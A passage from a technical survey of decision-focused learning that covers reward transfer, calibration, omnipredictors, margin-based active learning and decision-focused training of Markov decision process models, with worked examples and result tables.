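| SPO+, predictions rescaled to run from −10% to 10% | 94.9% | 82.9% | 89.4% |
| SPO+, moving a tenth of the way to the new portfolio | 9.6% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
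| Two-stage training | 93.4% | 83.1% | 89.7% |
| Historical average returns | 24.5% | 9.1% | 15.8% |

Turnover was almost as high with two-stage training, so decision-focused training can't be the main cause. Noisy monthly forecasts alone may cause high turnover. Cutting off extreme predictions reduced trading by 32% to 40%, which suggests that inflated predictions made some difference. Rescaling hardly reduced trading, but it sets the gap between the best and worst assets at 20 points every month, which is still much larger than the fee.

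Moving only a tenth of the way cuts turnover by about nine tenths, almost by definition. It also raised the yearly return on the Dow companies from 0.3% to 12.5%. That portfolio starts with equal amounts in every asset and changes slowly, so the improvement may come from diversification. Wang and Hasuike didn't test the same rule with two-stage training, which would have helped to show whether it does.

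### When the reward changes

The portfolio study kept the same objective throughout. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the objective changes. Its models predict how each action changes the state of the world, and a planner uses those predictions to maximize a reward. Sharma and colleagues trained each model for one reward and then planned with it for others.

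In the simplest test, an agent can move right or up. A step right covers 1.5 units and a step up covers 5, but the model uses one number for both. The training reward depends only on how far right the agent is, so decision-focused training sets that number near 1.5. A second reward grows with height up to 13 and then becomes a large penalty. From a height of 10, the model predicts that a step up will reach 11.5, but the agent lands at 15. Fitting the model for accuracy sets the number to 3.25, so the model at least predicts that the agent will pass 13. With up to 20% of the reward's weight on height, the decision-focused model's performance fell sharply, and the accurately fitted model generally held up better.

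The second test used a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumors. The training reward put 75% of its weight on shrinking the tumor and the rest on avoiding high drug concentrations. The decision-focused model had an error of 3.94 in predicting drug concentration, compared with 0.14 for the accurately fitted model. It also predicted lower concentrations later in treatment, even for the same dose and current concentration, while the accurately fitted model did not. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, plans from the decision-focused model shrank the tumor by about 20%.

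Sharma and colleagues' remedy is to maximize the average return over a stated range of rewards while keeping the return on the training reward above a chosen floor. With four to six doses, this robust method shrank the tumor by about 35%. It could match the decision-focused model on the training reward and still do better on average, because many models earn the same return on the training reward but different returns on the others.

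They also prove that if the model's one-step planning error under a given reward is at most ε, its estimate of the best achievable value is too low by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Their bound for a decision-focused model facing a new reward is γr/(1 − γ)², where r is the largest possible reward. The discounted total reward can't exceed r/(1 − γ), so this second bound is uninformative when γ is above ½. The robust method's bound is useful only if training makes ε small for the new reward.

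The method requires someone to specify the range of rewards in advance, and the program must plan for several rewards at every update. Its predictions are also still inaccurate, with a concentration error 12 times that of the accurate fit. In a third test, on records of 5,939 intensive-care stays, the robust method again did best when the reward changed. Sharma and colleagues estimated those results from past treatment rather than by having doctors follow the plans.

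As tasks are added, the predictions gradually become estimates of the routes' costs again. If the third route's known cost could be any number, the prediction for the first route would have to be exactly 4 to avoid every mistake. The prediction for the second route could still be anything above 4 until some task closed the first route.

### When the data change

A model can also perform worse under new conditions even when the decision it was trained for stays the same. Ordinary decision-focused training and two-stage training both fit the model only to past cases. Distributionally robust training instead minimizes expected cost under the worst distribution within some distance of the training data.

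One common distance between distributions, based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, rules out any outcome that the training distribution could not produce. Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, allows new outcomes but often makes the problem intractable. Liu also points out that neither distance reflects whether a shift in costs crosses from one normal cone to another.

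In *3D-Learning*, Wen, Fan and Yang (2026) search for the worst case with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. Limiting that model's training loss keeps the samples consistent with the data while still allowing cases that the data lack. They tested the method in simulations of reserving computing capacity for language models, where underestimating demand degrades the service and overestimating it wastes energy. On shifted workloads, it beat earlier robust methods and data augmentation on average and in the worst case. However, it requires training a diffusion model against the predictor. It also doesn't protect against a changed reward, because the formula for scoring decisions stays fixed during training.

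### Keeping predictions close to the truth

The simplest remedy is to minimize the decision loss plus λ times the squared error. Such mixtures, which an earlier section treated as an aid to training, also keep predictions usable for other decisions. Against the 10-minute route, the lines 7 + 2x and 3.4 + 6.5x both give perfect choices. Their squared errors are 226 and 77.1, so for any positive λ the second line has the lower combined loss. It also gives perfect choices against the 20-minute route. The least-squares line has a squared error of 73.8, so perfect decisions here require only slightly more error.

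The diameter bound also holds for any new linear problem with the same costs, so a mixture that keeps the error small is guaranteed to limit the damage on all such problems, though the guarantee is often loose. The mixture leads to worse decisions on the original problem when a simple model can't satisfy both aims. Futoma and co-authors (2020) used a related method for medical planning, fitting the data as well as possible while requiring a high return under one reward. Sharma and colleagues argue that this method still fails when the new reward is very different.

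### One predictor for many decision makers

Other researchers have tried to build predictors that people with different aims can all use. They usually start from calibration, which means that among cases given a 30% chance, the event happens 30% of the time.

Suppose treatment costs 4 and leaving a sick patient untreated costs 10, so a doctor should treat anyone whose chance of illness is above 40%. A model predicts a 30% chance for half the patients and 60% for the other half, but the true rates are 50% and 80%. The doctor treats only the second half and expects an average cost of 3.5 per patient, but the actual average is 4.5. With calibrated predictions of 50% and 80%, the doctor would have treated everyone and correctly expected an average cost of 4.

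When there are many possible outcomes, full calibration can take an amount of data that grows exponentially with their number. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore proposed decision calibration, which only covers people choosing among K actions. Let p̂ be the predicted probabilities, Y the real outcome and Ŷ a simulated outcome drawn from p̂. The predictor is decision calibrated if

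E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))]

for every loss ℓ with K actions and every rule δ that would be best under some such loss. In words, the average loss that people calculate from the predictions is the one they actually get.

Nobody in this group can do better on average by switching to a rule designed for someone else's loss, because each person's own rule is best under the predicted probabilities and the predicted losses match the real ones. The data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes.

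Zhao and colleagues' algorithm searches for the division of predictions into K regions with the largest average errors, corrects the predictions in each region, and repeats. They tested it on images of seven kinds of skin lesion, with 500 random loss functions and three actions. It narrowed the gap between predicted and actual losses and slightly improved the decisions. Finding the worst division is the hard part, and they use an approximation for it. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions.

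Decision calibration also allows uninformative predictions. A model that gives every patient in the example a 65% chance of illness passes the test. If treatment cost 6, the doctor would treat everyone, at an average cost of 6. Separate predictions of 50% and 80% would lower the average cost to 5.5.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, set a goal that can rule out such models. An omnipredictor is a single model f whose predictions each user can convert into actions that suit their own loss. For every loss ℓ in a chosen family, there must be a conversion k such that

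expected loss of k(f(x)) ≤ lowest expected loss of any model in C + δ,

where C is a class of competing models and δ is now a small tolerance. The user therefore does nearly as well as with the best model in C for that particular loss, without going back to the data.

Their method builds one by dividing the cases into groups until every model in C has at most a small covariance with the outcome within each group. It then predicts each group's average outcome. In the medical example, putting all the patients in one group leaves a covariance of 0.075 between being in the second half and being ill. If C includes that distinction and the limit on covariance is strict enough, the method has to split the group.

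The guarantee covers convex losses that don't change too steeply. Within a group, a competing model's output contains almost no information about the outcome, so under such a loss the model can do little better than a single fixed action. The group's average outcome is enough to find the best such action. The guarantee can fail for nonconvex losses, and the omnipredictor may have to be more complex than any model in C. The result also assumes that each action is a single number, so it doesn't directly cover choosing a route through 40 road segments.

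*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies how much users could gain by adjusting a model's predictions before acting on them. If every adjustment is allowed, no finite sample is enough to estimate the largest possible gain. Estimating it becomes manageable when adjustments can't reverse the order of two predictions. Isotonic regression, a standard method, finds a single adjustment of this kind that does nearly as well as the best one for every user's loss. It can correct a distorted scale, as in the line 7 + 2x, but it can't separate cases that the model gave the same prediction.

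### When one fixed decision is enough

Someone who uses a predictor for only one decision can reply that its numbers don't need to mean anything. Sharma and colleagues write that Grimm and co-authors (2020) and Nikishin and co-authors (2022) see having many equally good models as an advantage when only the agent's return matters, because it makes a good one easier to find.

I find no flaw in that argument as long as the options, the objective and any outside costs stay fixed, and new cases resemble the old ones.

 

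The reply also holds if a company keeps the true costs and retrains whenever a route opens, because it then loses only computing time. Sharma and colleagues' planners can't do this, because they lose access to the simulator once training ends.

The reply is weaker when people use the predictions to check the system. A doctor who trusted the chemotherapy model's coefficients would draw false conclusions about how the drug behaves. Zhao and colleagues note that a hospital may be unable to follow up on all its patients, so it may learn the real outcomes late or never. The model's predicted losses are then the main warning of trouble, and a model trained only to choose the right action can get those losses badly wrong.

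## Which labels are worth buying when only the decision matters?

A hospital that can't follow up on every patient has to choose which outcomes to record, and a company that pays people to rate AI outputs has to choose which outputs they rate. In machine learning, these recorded outcomes and ratings are called labels. In active learning, a program chooses which labels to request, and most methods request them where predictions are least certain. When the predictions are used only as inputs to an optimizer, many of those labels are useless because the uncertainty they reduce doesn't affect the decision.

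*Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) traces the idea of choosing experiments by their effect on decisions to Bayesian work by Lindley, DeGroot and Dawid. It credits Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007) with an early effort to extend active learning beyond prediction problems.

The driver in the earlier example chooses between a 10-minute route and one that averages 8, 9, 11 or 28 minutes in traffic grades 0, 1, 2 and 3. A label here is one timed trip on the second route. In grade 3, more trips would sharpen the 28-minute estimate, but the driver should avoid that route anyway. In grades 1 and 2, the averages are within a minute of 10, so a few more trips could change the choice. Liu makes the same point with an example in which a feature runs from 0 to 8, the best decision switches near 1, and the useful data lie between 0 and 2.

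### How far a prediction is from a different decision

The distance to degeneracy makes this idea precise. It is the distance from a predicted cost vector to the nearest one for which two decisions tie. If the feasible set has flat sides, the distance is

ν(ĉ) = min over corners v ≠ w(ĉ) of ĉ·(v − w(ĉ)) / ‖v − w(ĉ)‖.

The numerator is the extra predicted cost of the alternative v. Dividing it by the distance between the two decisions gives a distance between cost vectors. For two routes, the denominator is always √2.

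Suppose the true mean costs lie within 0.5 of the prediction.

| Prediction | Predicted gap | Distance to degeneracy | Could the other route be better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | 1 | 0.71 | No |
| (4, 4.2) | 0.2 | 0.14 | Yes, for example if the true means are (4.3, 3.9) |

Liu, Grigas and colleagues (2023) proved in *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* that two cost vectors give the same decision if the distance between them is less than the larger of their distances to degeneracy. The first prediction's decision is therefore certain to be optimal for the average costs, though not for any single day's costs, and the driver needs no label. This guarantee depends on how far off the prediction could be, and if it could be off by 0.8, neither decision would be certain.

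For the second prediction, a label may change the choice. But even in the worst case within the radius, the wrong route takes only 0.51 minutes longer on average.

In a larger network, the distance also depends on how much the two routes overlap. On the five-by-five grid from earlier sections, suppose the best two routes have predicted times 1 minute apart. If they differ only in which way they go around one block, the distance is 0.5. If they share no segments, it is 0.25, because small errors can add up over 16 segments instead of four.

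Liu and colleagues showed that the program only has to check the corners next to the chosen one. If it misses one of those corners, it can overestimate the distance and skip a label it needed.

### Buying labels below a threshold

Their algorithm, MBAL-SPO (margin-based active learning for the SPO loss), handles contexts that arrive one at a time. It starts with a set of candidate models and works as follows:

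1. During a warm-up, buy a label for every context and fit a first model.
2. Process later contexts in batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, keeping the model and the threshold fixed within each batch.
3. For each context, predict the costs and compute the distance to degeneracy. Buy the label only if the distance is below the threshold.
4. At the end of the batch, find the candidate with the lowest training loss on that batch's labels. Discard every candidate whose loss is higher by more than a set slack.
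5. Update the slack and the threshold, then start the next batch with the new model.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the slack shrinks as one over the square root of the batch size, and the threshold as one over its fourth root. When the batch grows from 1,024 contexts to 16,384, the slack falls to a quarter of its earlier value and the threshold to half. Each new fit uses only the current batch's labels, but earlier labels still matter because they have already ruled out some candidates.

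The algorithm counts the loss on a skipped context as zero. This is harmless when training uses the decision loss itself and the threshold is large enough. All remaining candidates then make the same decision in that context, so its label would add the same amount to each candidate's score. SPO+ and squared error can differ between candidates that make the same decision, so these losses need a separate analysis.

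### When choosing labels saves labels

The savings depend on how much probability lies near the boundaries between normal cones. Liu and colleagues assume that an optimal prediction falls within r of a boundary with probability at most a constant times r^κ. Here κ plays much the same role as α in the margin condition of Hu and colleagues. The table shows how the bounds change when the number of contexts T grows 16-fold, ignoring logarithmic factors.

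| κ | Bound on expected labels | Bound on excess decision loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4), 8 times as many | 1/T^(1/2), falls to a quarter |
| 2 | T^(1/2), 4 times as many | 1/T^(1/2), falls to a quarter |
| 3 | T^(1/4), twice as many | 1/T^(3/4), falls to an eighth |
| 4 | Almost unchanged | 1/T, falls to a sixteenth |

These results require exact minimization of the decision loss and that any model with nearly the lowest loss make predictions close to those of an optimal model. Liu and colleagues verify the second condition for problems with finitely many contexts and for one continuous example.

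Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that, with unrestricted noise and features, no active learning method can guarantee a better rate than ordinary supervised learning. For example, MBAL-SPO requests almost every label if almost every context is close to a tie.

A learner that labels only a small share of contexts can also need about as many labels as one that labels them all. In the earlier example, the average cost per unit is x − θ and the model has to estimate θ. Every label gives an equally noisy reading of θ, whatever x is. MBAL-SPO labels a shrinking share of the contexts, but a learner that labels everything can stop after seeing fewer contexts. In Liu and colleagues' version of this example, both need on the order of 1/ε labels to bring the excess decision loss down to ε.

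A learner can reach the same accuracy with fewer labels only if it finds labels near the boundaries that are more informative about the model than typical ones. Liu and colleagues constructed such a case for a linear model trained on squared error. In 99.5% of contexts, the features are small and the predictions are at least a short distance from every boundary. The remaining contexts have much larger features, and some fall right beside a boundary. A large feature magnifies any error in its coefficient, which makes the error easier to detect despite the noise.

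In one setting, MBAL-SPO reaches the target accuracy with at most 75,338 labels, while supervised learning needs at least 199,620. But MBAL-SPO must search about 4.3 billion contexts to find them, so the guarantee is useful only where unlabeled contexts cost almost nothing.

Their condition for squared error also rules out a freely fitted intercept, which most linear models have. The intercept adds the same amount to the prediction in every context, so choosing contexts carefully cannot make labels more informative about it.

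### Routes and prices

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated routes through a three-by-three grid with six possible paths and a five-by-five grid with 70. The linear model was correctly specified. Most contexts were easy, with 3% near a boundary on the small grid and 15% on the large one. Supervised learning used the same number of labels, but took contexts as they arrived, without selecting among them. The table shows average regret over 30 trials with 5,000 labels, in millionths of a cost unit.

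| Training loss | Small grid, unselected | Small grid, MBAL-SPO | Large grid, unselected | Large grid, MBAL-SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | 109 | 1.0 | 299 | 180 |
| Squared error | 0.31 | 0.060 | 36 | 22 |

With SPO+, choosing labels cut regret by a factor of 108 on the small grid and 1.7 on the large one. But squared error, which takes less compute, did better with unselected labels than SPO+ did with chosen ones on both grids, so the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of labels. This fits the theory from earlier sections, which favors two-stage training when the model is correctly specified.

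In the pricing test, a retailer prices each of three products at $60, $80 or $90, and each label is a survey that estimates one customer's demand at every price. The model was misspecified because it was linear, while demand was exponential in the features. With SPO+, MBAL-SPO selected about 1,050 of 2,247 customers to survey and had an average regret of 0.018, compared with 0.160 for the same number of surveys without selection. With squared error, it selected only 288 customers and had a regret of 3.10, compared with 2.49 without selection, a difference well within the uncertainty.

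These ratios probably overstate the typical advantage, because Liu and colleagues compared several ways of generating the data and kept those on which MBAL-SPO did best relative to supervised learning. They used fresh data for the final tests, so the gains are real for those settings. On the large grid with SPO+, MBAL-SPO had no clear advantage when the noise was tripled.

### Comparing directions instead of solving

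Computing distances to degeneracy can be slow when the feasible set is complicated. In *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed a score that needs no solver. For each context, they scale every candidate model's predicted cost vector to length 1, because its length doesn't affect the decision. The score is the largest distance between any two of the scaled vectors.

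The table compares this directional score with ordinary distance for two candidates that predict the costs of two routes.

| Context | First candidate | Second candidate | Same route? | Ordinary distance | Directional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 5) | (8, 10) | Yes | 6.40 | 0 |
| B | (4, 5) | (5, 4) | No | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| C | (4, 5) | (4, 12) | Yes | 7.00 | 0.35 |

If A and B are the only contexts, allocating experiments by ordinary distance puts 82% of them in A, where both candidates lead to the same route. The directional score puts them all in B. But it ranks C above B, even though both candidates also lead to the same route in C. The directional score is therefore only a rough guide, because it doesn't account for where the boundaries between decisions lie.

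The program picks each context with probability proportional to its score. It then reweights the results, so that those from a context that makes up 10% of cases but 40% of experiments get a quarter of their usual weight. After each experiment, it discards candidates whose decision loss is too far above the lowest. Discarding candidates still requires the solver, so the program avoids it only when choosing experiments.

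Wan and colleagues proved a limit on how long the process takes, under three assumptions. The set of candidates is finite, every suboptimal candidate has an expected decision loss at least α above the best, and every prediction's distance to degeneracy is at least a fraction η of its length. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program has discarded every suboptimal candidate once the number of experiments reaches

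(3(4γL)²/α²) · log(2M/(α²δ)).

Here M is the number of candidates, and γ is the sum of the initial directional scores over all contexts. L is the diameter of the feasible set times the length of the largest cost vector, divided by 2η. Halving the gap α slightly more than quadruples the number of experiments.

The limit shows that the process ends, but it can be too large to help much in planning a budget. With two routes, 15 contexts with a score of 0.2 each, five candidates, cost vectors no longer than 6.4, and η and α both equal to 0.1, the formula gives almost 900 million experiments for 95% confidence.

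Under the same theorem, a method using ordinary distance and squared error may never finish. Suppose the true mean costs of two routes are (4, 4.2), and two candidates predict (4, 4.7) and (4, 3.7). Both are off by 0.5 on the second route, so no amount of data will reliably separate them by squared error, although only the first picks the better route. The published proof uses a similar pair and just one context, which leaves no choice of experiment. The result therefore supports judging candidates by decision loss rather than selecting experiments by direction. Wan and colleagues also give a two-context example in which the directional score helps even with squared error.

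### Diagnosis and text tasks

Their first experiment used more than 60,000 patient records to choose a model for diagnosing cardiovascular disease. They divided the patients into 15 types, and each label revealed the true condition of one patient of a chosen type. The five candidates were linear models already trained on between 10 and 10,000 records. The table shows how much higher the chosen model's decision loss was than the best candidate's, averaged over 100 trials.

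| Cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm | Directional score, decision loss | Ordinary distance, decision loss | Directional score, squared error | Ordinary distance, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47% | 2.56% | 3.20% | 3.13% |
| 3 | 0.29% | 0.26% | 10.27% | 10.45% |
| 5 | 0.00% | 2.43% | 18.15% | 16.07% |
| 10 | 0.00% | 3.00% | 22.51% | 21.74% |

Most of the gain came from judging candidates by decision loss. At higher cost ratios, the directional score removed the last two or three percentage points, but it made no consistent difference with squared error. The experiment's task was easier than building a diagnostic model, because one candidate had already been trained on 10,000 labeled records.

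The second experiment assigned five text tasks, such as translation and summarization, to four language models. ChatGPT-5 could do one task, and Gemma3, Qwen1.5 and Deepseek-llm could do up to two each. People rated the outputs for 50 short texts from 1 to 5. Based on the average ratings, the best assignment has ChatGPT-5 do the translation, for a total score of 21.8 across the five tasks. Using it to extend texts instead gives at most 21.3. Raising every model's summarization score by half a point would not change the best assignment, because one of the models has to write the summary in any case.

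The directional method with decision loss again gave the best assignments. The methods that used squared error predicted the ratings well but didn't settle on the best assignment. The evidence is limited because the candidates were averages of resampled ratings and the test set was a fifth of a small dataset.

In both experiments, each label was a full set of outcomes or scores. *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (2026) instead measures selected combinations of costs. Each measurement checks one boundary of a normal cone, and a bounded number of them guarantees the exact decision. To choose between two routes, for example, the difference between their costs is enough. A later section covers a similar idea, asking people for comparisons instead of cost vectors.

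### When a skipped label was needed

A model can be wrong and still be far from every boundary. Suppose that after a few unlucky trips, the driver's model predicts 14 minutes for the second route in traffic grade 0, where the true average is 8. The prediction (10, 14) has a distance to degeneracy of 2.83, so with a threshold of 1, MBAL-SPO skips the label and the driver keeps taking the slower route. Labels from other grades may correct the error if the grades share coefficients, but a model with a separate value for each grade would never correct it.

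The guarantees avoid this by requiring a threshold that is large compared with the model's possible error in any context. The right starting value depends on the noise and on other constants that users rarely know. Liu and colleagues tuned it on separate simulated data, which a real user would have to pay to label. In a ten-trial test with SPO+ on the large grid, selecting labels reduced regret by 37% compared with unselected labels. Halving the starting threshold changed this to an increase of about 66%, though the uncertainty range for the increase included zero.

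Buying labels for a small random share of the skipped contexts would be a sensible safeguard. If 1% of 10,000 skipped contexts are labeled, those 100 labels should reveal an error that affects 10% of the skipped contexts. An error that affects only 1% would show up about once, too rarely to distinguish from noise.

Measuring how well the system works overall also requires a random sample. Reweighting, as in Wan and colleagues' method, can correct for contexts that the program rarely labels, but not for those it never labels.

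Skipped labels can also matter later. In the previous section, when roadworks slowed the fixed route, the driver could repair the model by averaging the observed times for the second route. A driver who had skipped the labels in grade 3 would have no trips to average. Old labels are most likely to be missing for the contexts that were furthest from a tie, and a large change in the alternatives can bring those contexts close to one.

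## How are models of sequential decision problems trained for the policy they produce?

A driver picks a route once, but a health worker who can phone only a few patients each week must choose whom to call every week, and each call can change who needs one next. The decision in such a problem is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state of a Markov decision process (MDP). If some transition probabilities or rewards are unknown, a model can predict them from features such as a patient's age.

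Sequential decision problems complicate decision-focused training in two ways. First, the solver becomes a planning program or a reinforcement learning run, and the policy it returns may have thousands of parameters. Second, the data rarely include the true costs of every option. They are usually trajectories, which record the states, actions and rewards under the policy in use at the time. The training program has to estimate from these trajectories how much reward a different policy would have earned.

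### Scoring a policy on old records

This kind of estimate is called off-policy evaluation. *Learning MDPs from Features* (Wang, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) used it as the training signal. Its version gives more weight to trajectories that the new policy would likely have produced. At each step, it divides the new policy's probability of the recorded action by the old policy's probability. The trajectory's weight is the product of these ratios.

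Suppose the old policy phoned a patient in half of all weeks, at random, and the new one would phone in 90% of them. A week with a call has a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a week without one has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Multiplied over seven weeks, these ratios give a weight of 61 to a patient who was called every week and a weight near zero to one who was never called. With 100 recorded patients, the estimate for the seventh week is about as reliable as a plain average over three patients.

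Training that maximizes such an estimate can also exploit its errors by moving toward policies that match a few records that had good outcomes by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the effective number of trajectories shrinks. They took this penalized score from *POPCORN*, by Futoma et al., which presents a method designed for medical settings where only past records are available.

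### Differentiating through the planner

Write w for the model's weights, θ for the MDP parameters it predicts and π for the parameters of the resulting policy. The gradient for training is

dEval/dw = (dEval/dπ) · (dπ/dθ) · (dθ/dw).

The first factor comes from the off-policy score and the last from ordinary backpropagation. For the middle one, let J be the return that the policy would earn in the predicted MDP. At the best policy, the gradient of J with respect to π is zero. Implicit differentiation of that condition, as in OptNet, gives

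dπ/dθ = −(∇²_π J)⁻¹ ∇²_θπ J.

This requires a policy that changes smoothly with θ, such as one that chooses actions at random with gradually shifting probabilities.

Wang and colleagues estimate both second-derivative matrices by simulating trajectories in the predicted MDP. One of these matrices must then be inverted, which is difficult because a policy network with 10,000 weights gives it 100 million entries. The approximation that needs the least computation replaces this matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix, which treats J as equally curved in every direction. If the true curvature is 1 in one direction and 100 in another, the second direction then counts 100 times too much relative to the first.

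Their preferred method keeps the part of the matrix that depends only on first derivatives and uses the identity matrix for the rest. With 100 simulated trajectories, a standard formula reduces the work to inverting a 100-by-100 matrix. They also add the two-stage loss with a weight of 0.1, so the method combines the two kinds of training.

They tested it on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid with unknown rewards, where a fifth of the squares between start and goal are cliffs with a penalty of about 10 points. In the second, a ranger visits one of 20 sites at a time to remove poachers' snares without knowing how often poachers set them. In the third, a health worker checks on one of five tuberculosis patients each day for 30 days. The training records came from either a random or a nearly optimal policy. The table shows off-policy scores on new MDPs,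 averaged over 30 runs. The last two columns differ in the condition that defines the best policy, with one based on the policy's return and the other on the Bellman equation, which links each state's value to the values of the states that follow.

| Task and records | Two-stage | Decision-focused, return | Decision-focused, Bellman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −12.0 ± 1.3 | −11.2 ± 1.2 | −11.3 ± 1.4 |
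| Grid, nearly optimal | 4.2 ± 0.8 | 5.5 ± 0.8 | 4.8 ± 0.8 |
| Snares, random | 0.8 ± 0.3 | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 0.4 |
| Snares, nearly optimal | 3.7 ± 0.3 | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 4.3 ± 0.3 |
| Tuberculosis, random | 35.8 ± 1.5 | 38.4 ± 1.5 | 38.6 ± 1.6 |
| Tuberculosis, nearly optimal | 38.7 ± 1.6 | 40.8 ± 1.7 | 41.1 ± 1.7 |

Decision-focused training scored higher in all twelve comparisons, but only one gap, 4.8 against 3.7 on the snares, is clearly larger than the reported ranges. The identity shortcut was inconsistent, with one version scoring best on the grid with random records (−9.6) and another scoring worst on the snares (−0.1).

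### Models that only have to get values right

A model trained this way may describe the world badly. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) shows what a model must get right for planning. Many planners repeatedly apply a Bellman update, which replaces an estimate v of each state's value with the immediate reward plus the discounted average of v over the next states. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results with either model.

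Suppose an action leads to state A or state C with equal chance and never to B, and the planner's value function v assigns A, B and C the values 0, 5 and 10. The average value of the next state is 5. A model in which the action always leads to B also gives 5, so it is equivalent for this v even though every transition it predicts is wrong. Now add a second function that assigns the states 0, 0 and 10. The true average is again 5, but the model gives 0. Only the true probabilities match both averages.

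Grimm and colleagues proved that, in general, the set of equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only the true model is left. In the same way, adding tasks in the routing problem forced the predicted costs back toward the true ones. Grimm and colleagues also proved that maximum likelihood can fail to find an equivalent model even when the model class contains one. In tests on a small navigation game, a small catching game and a pole-balancing task, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained on likelihood, especially when the models were very restricted.

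Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, required even less of the model, which only has to give the right update for one function, the true optimal action values (Q-values). Their agent learns Q-values from transitions that the model generates. It then checks these values against real experience and adjusts the model to reduce the mismatch, using implicit differentiation to compute the gradient.

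They compared two limits on the error in the Q-values. If the model's rewards are off by at most ε_r, its transition probabilities by at most ε_p in total, and rewards run from 0 to r_max, the limit is

ε_r/(1 − γ) + γε_p r_max/(2(1 − γ)²),

where γ is the discount factor. If the Bellman update is off by at most ε, the limit is ε/(1 − γ). The second looks much better because it has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). But take γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, exact rewards and ε_p = 0.01. The first limit is 49.5, out of a highest possible value of 100. The same transition error can put the Bellman update off by 0.495, and the second formula then also gives 49.5. The advantage is therefore real only if training for the update actually makes ε smaller.

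In the pole-balancing task, with a single hidden unit in the model, the control-oriented agent scored higher than the likelihood-based one and reached the maximum score of 500 in one run. Yet its model predicted the next state less accurately than an untrained, randomly initialized model. It predicted an almost constant cart velocity, whereas the likelihood-based model used its one hidden unit to track that velocity. The control-oriented agent also coped better when Nikishin and colleagues added pure noise to the state.

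A version of value equivalence with a fixed set of policies and functions failed as soon as they added any noise variables, so the choice of functions matters a lot. Like Wang and colleagues, they tried replacing the inverse with the identity matrix, but here the true inverse brought no benefit, so they kept the identity matrix.

### Planning as a linear program

Written in terms of the occupancy measure y, the discounted visit counts from the first section, planning in an MDP is the linear program

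maximize r·y subject to Hy = μ and y ≥ 0.

Here r holds the rewards and μ the starting probabilities. Each row of H requires the visits to one state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026) differentiate this program directly. The solution uses one action per state, so the gradient requires inverting a matrix with one row per state instead of one row per state-action pair. In their inventory task, with 36 stock levels and 31 order sizes, the matrix has 36 rows instead of 1,116.

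In earlier sections, the gradient of a linear program's solution was zero because the prediction changed only the objective. Here the predicted transition probabilities enter H, so the solution changes even when the same actions stay optimal. If only the rewards are unknown, H is fixed and the gradient is zero again.

A changing feasible set also makes a new error possible. Suppose a machine earns 1 a day while it works, has a 10% chance each day of breaking for good, and the discount factor is 0.9. Its expected discounted number of working days is 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26. A model that predicts no breakdowns gives 10. If training multiplies the true reward by the predicted occupancy, the false model scores 10 and the true one 5.26, even though there is no decision to make.

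Zhao and colleagues fix this with the loss

−r·y + ν·(H_true y − μ) + ρ‖H_true y − μ‖²,

where ν is the true value of starting in each state and ρ is a positive weight. For the machine, the false occupancy exceeds the true flow of visits into the working state by 0.9. The second term therefore adds 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74, which exactly cancels the inflated score, and the squared term makes the false model worse than the true one. They proved that the true parameters always minimize this loss. To reach the minimum, a model must predict how often the best policy really visits each state, which is more than choosing the right actions requires.

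The gradient still jumps when the optimal actions change. To reduce the jumps, the method solves several versions of the program with random mixtures of the constraints and averages the solutions. The proof doesn't cover this averaging step. For large problems, the method also learns to group similar states. The table shows approximate regret on pole balancing, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Regret |
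|---|---|
| Two-stage training | 45 |
| Occupancy program, plain gradient | 24 |
| Older method, differentiating a quadratic version | 10 |
| Occupancy program with random mixtures | 9 |
| Occupancy program with mixtures and 90 learned features | 3 |

The last method also trained 7.5 times as fast as the older one, and about 40 times as fast on an inventory problem with 101 stock levels. On the inventory problem, it did modestly better than two-stage training. Training for the inventory problem and a grid with cliffs used the true rewards and transition probabilities of every example, which few real datasets contain. Training for pole balancing needed only logged transitions.

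### Ranking policies that people have already written

Sometimes the user already has candidate policies and only needs to evaluate them. For example, a doctor may have five treatment plans and want to know which is best and what each would do to the patient. A simulator for this purpose is often called a digital twin. Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *DT²*, train one to rank candidate policies correctly.

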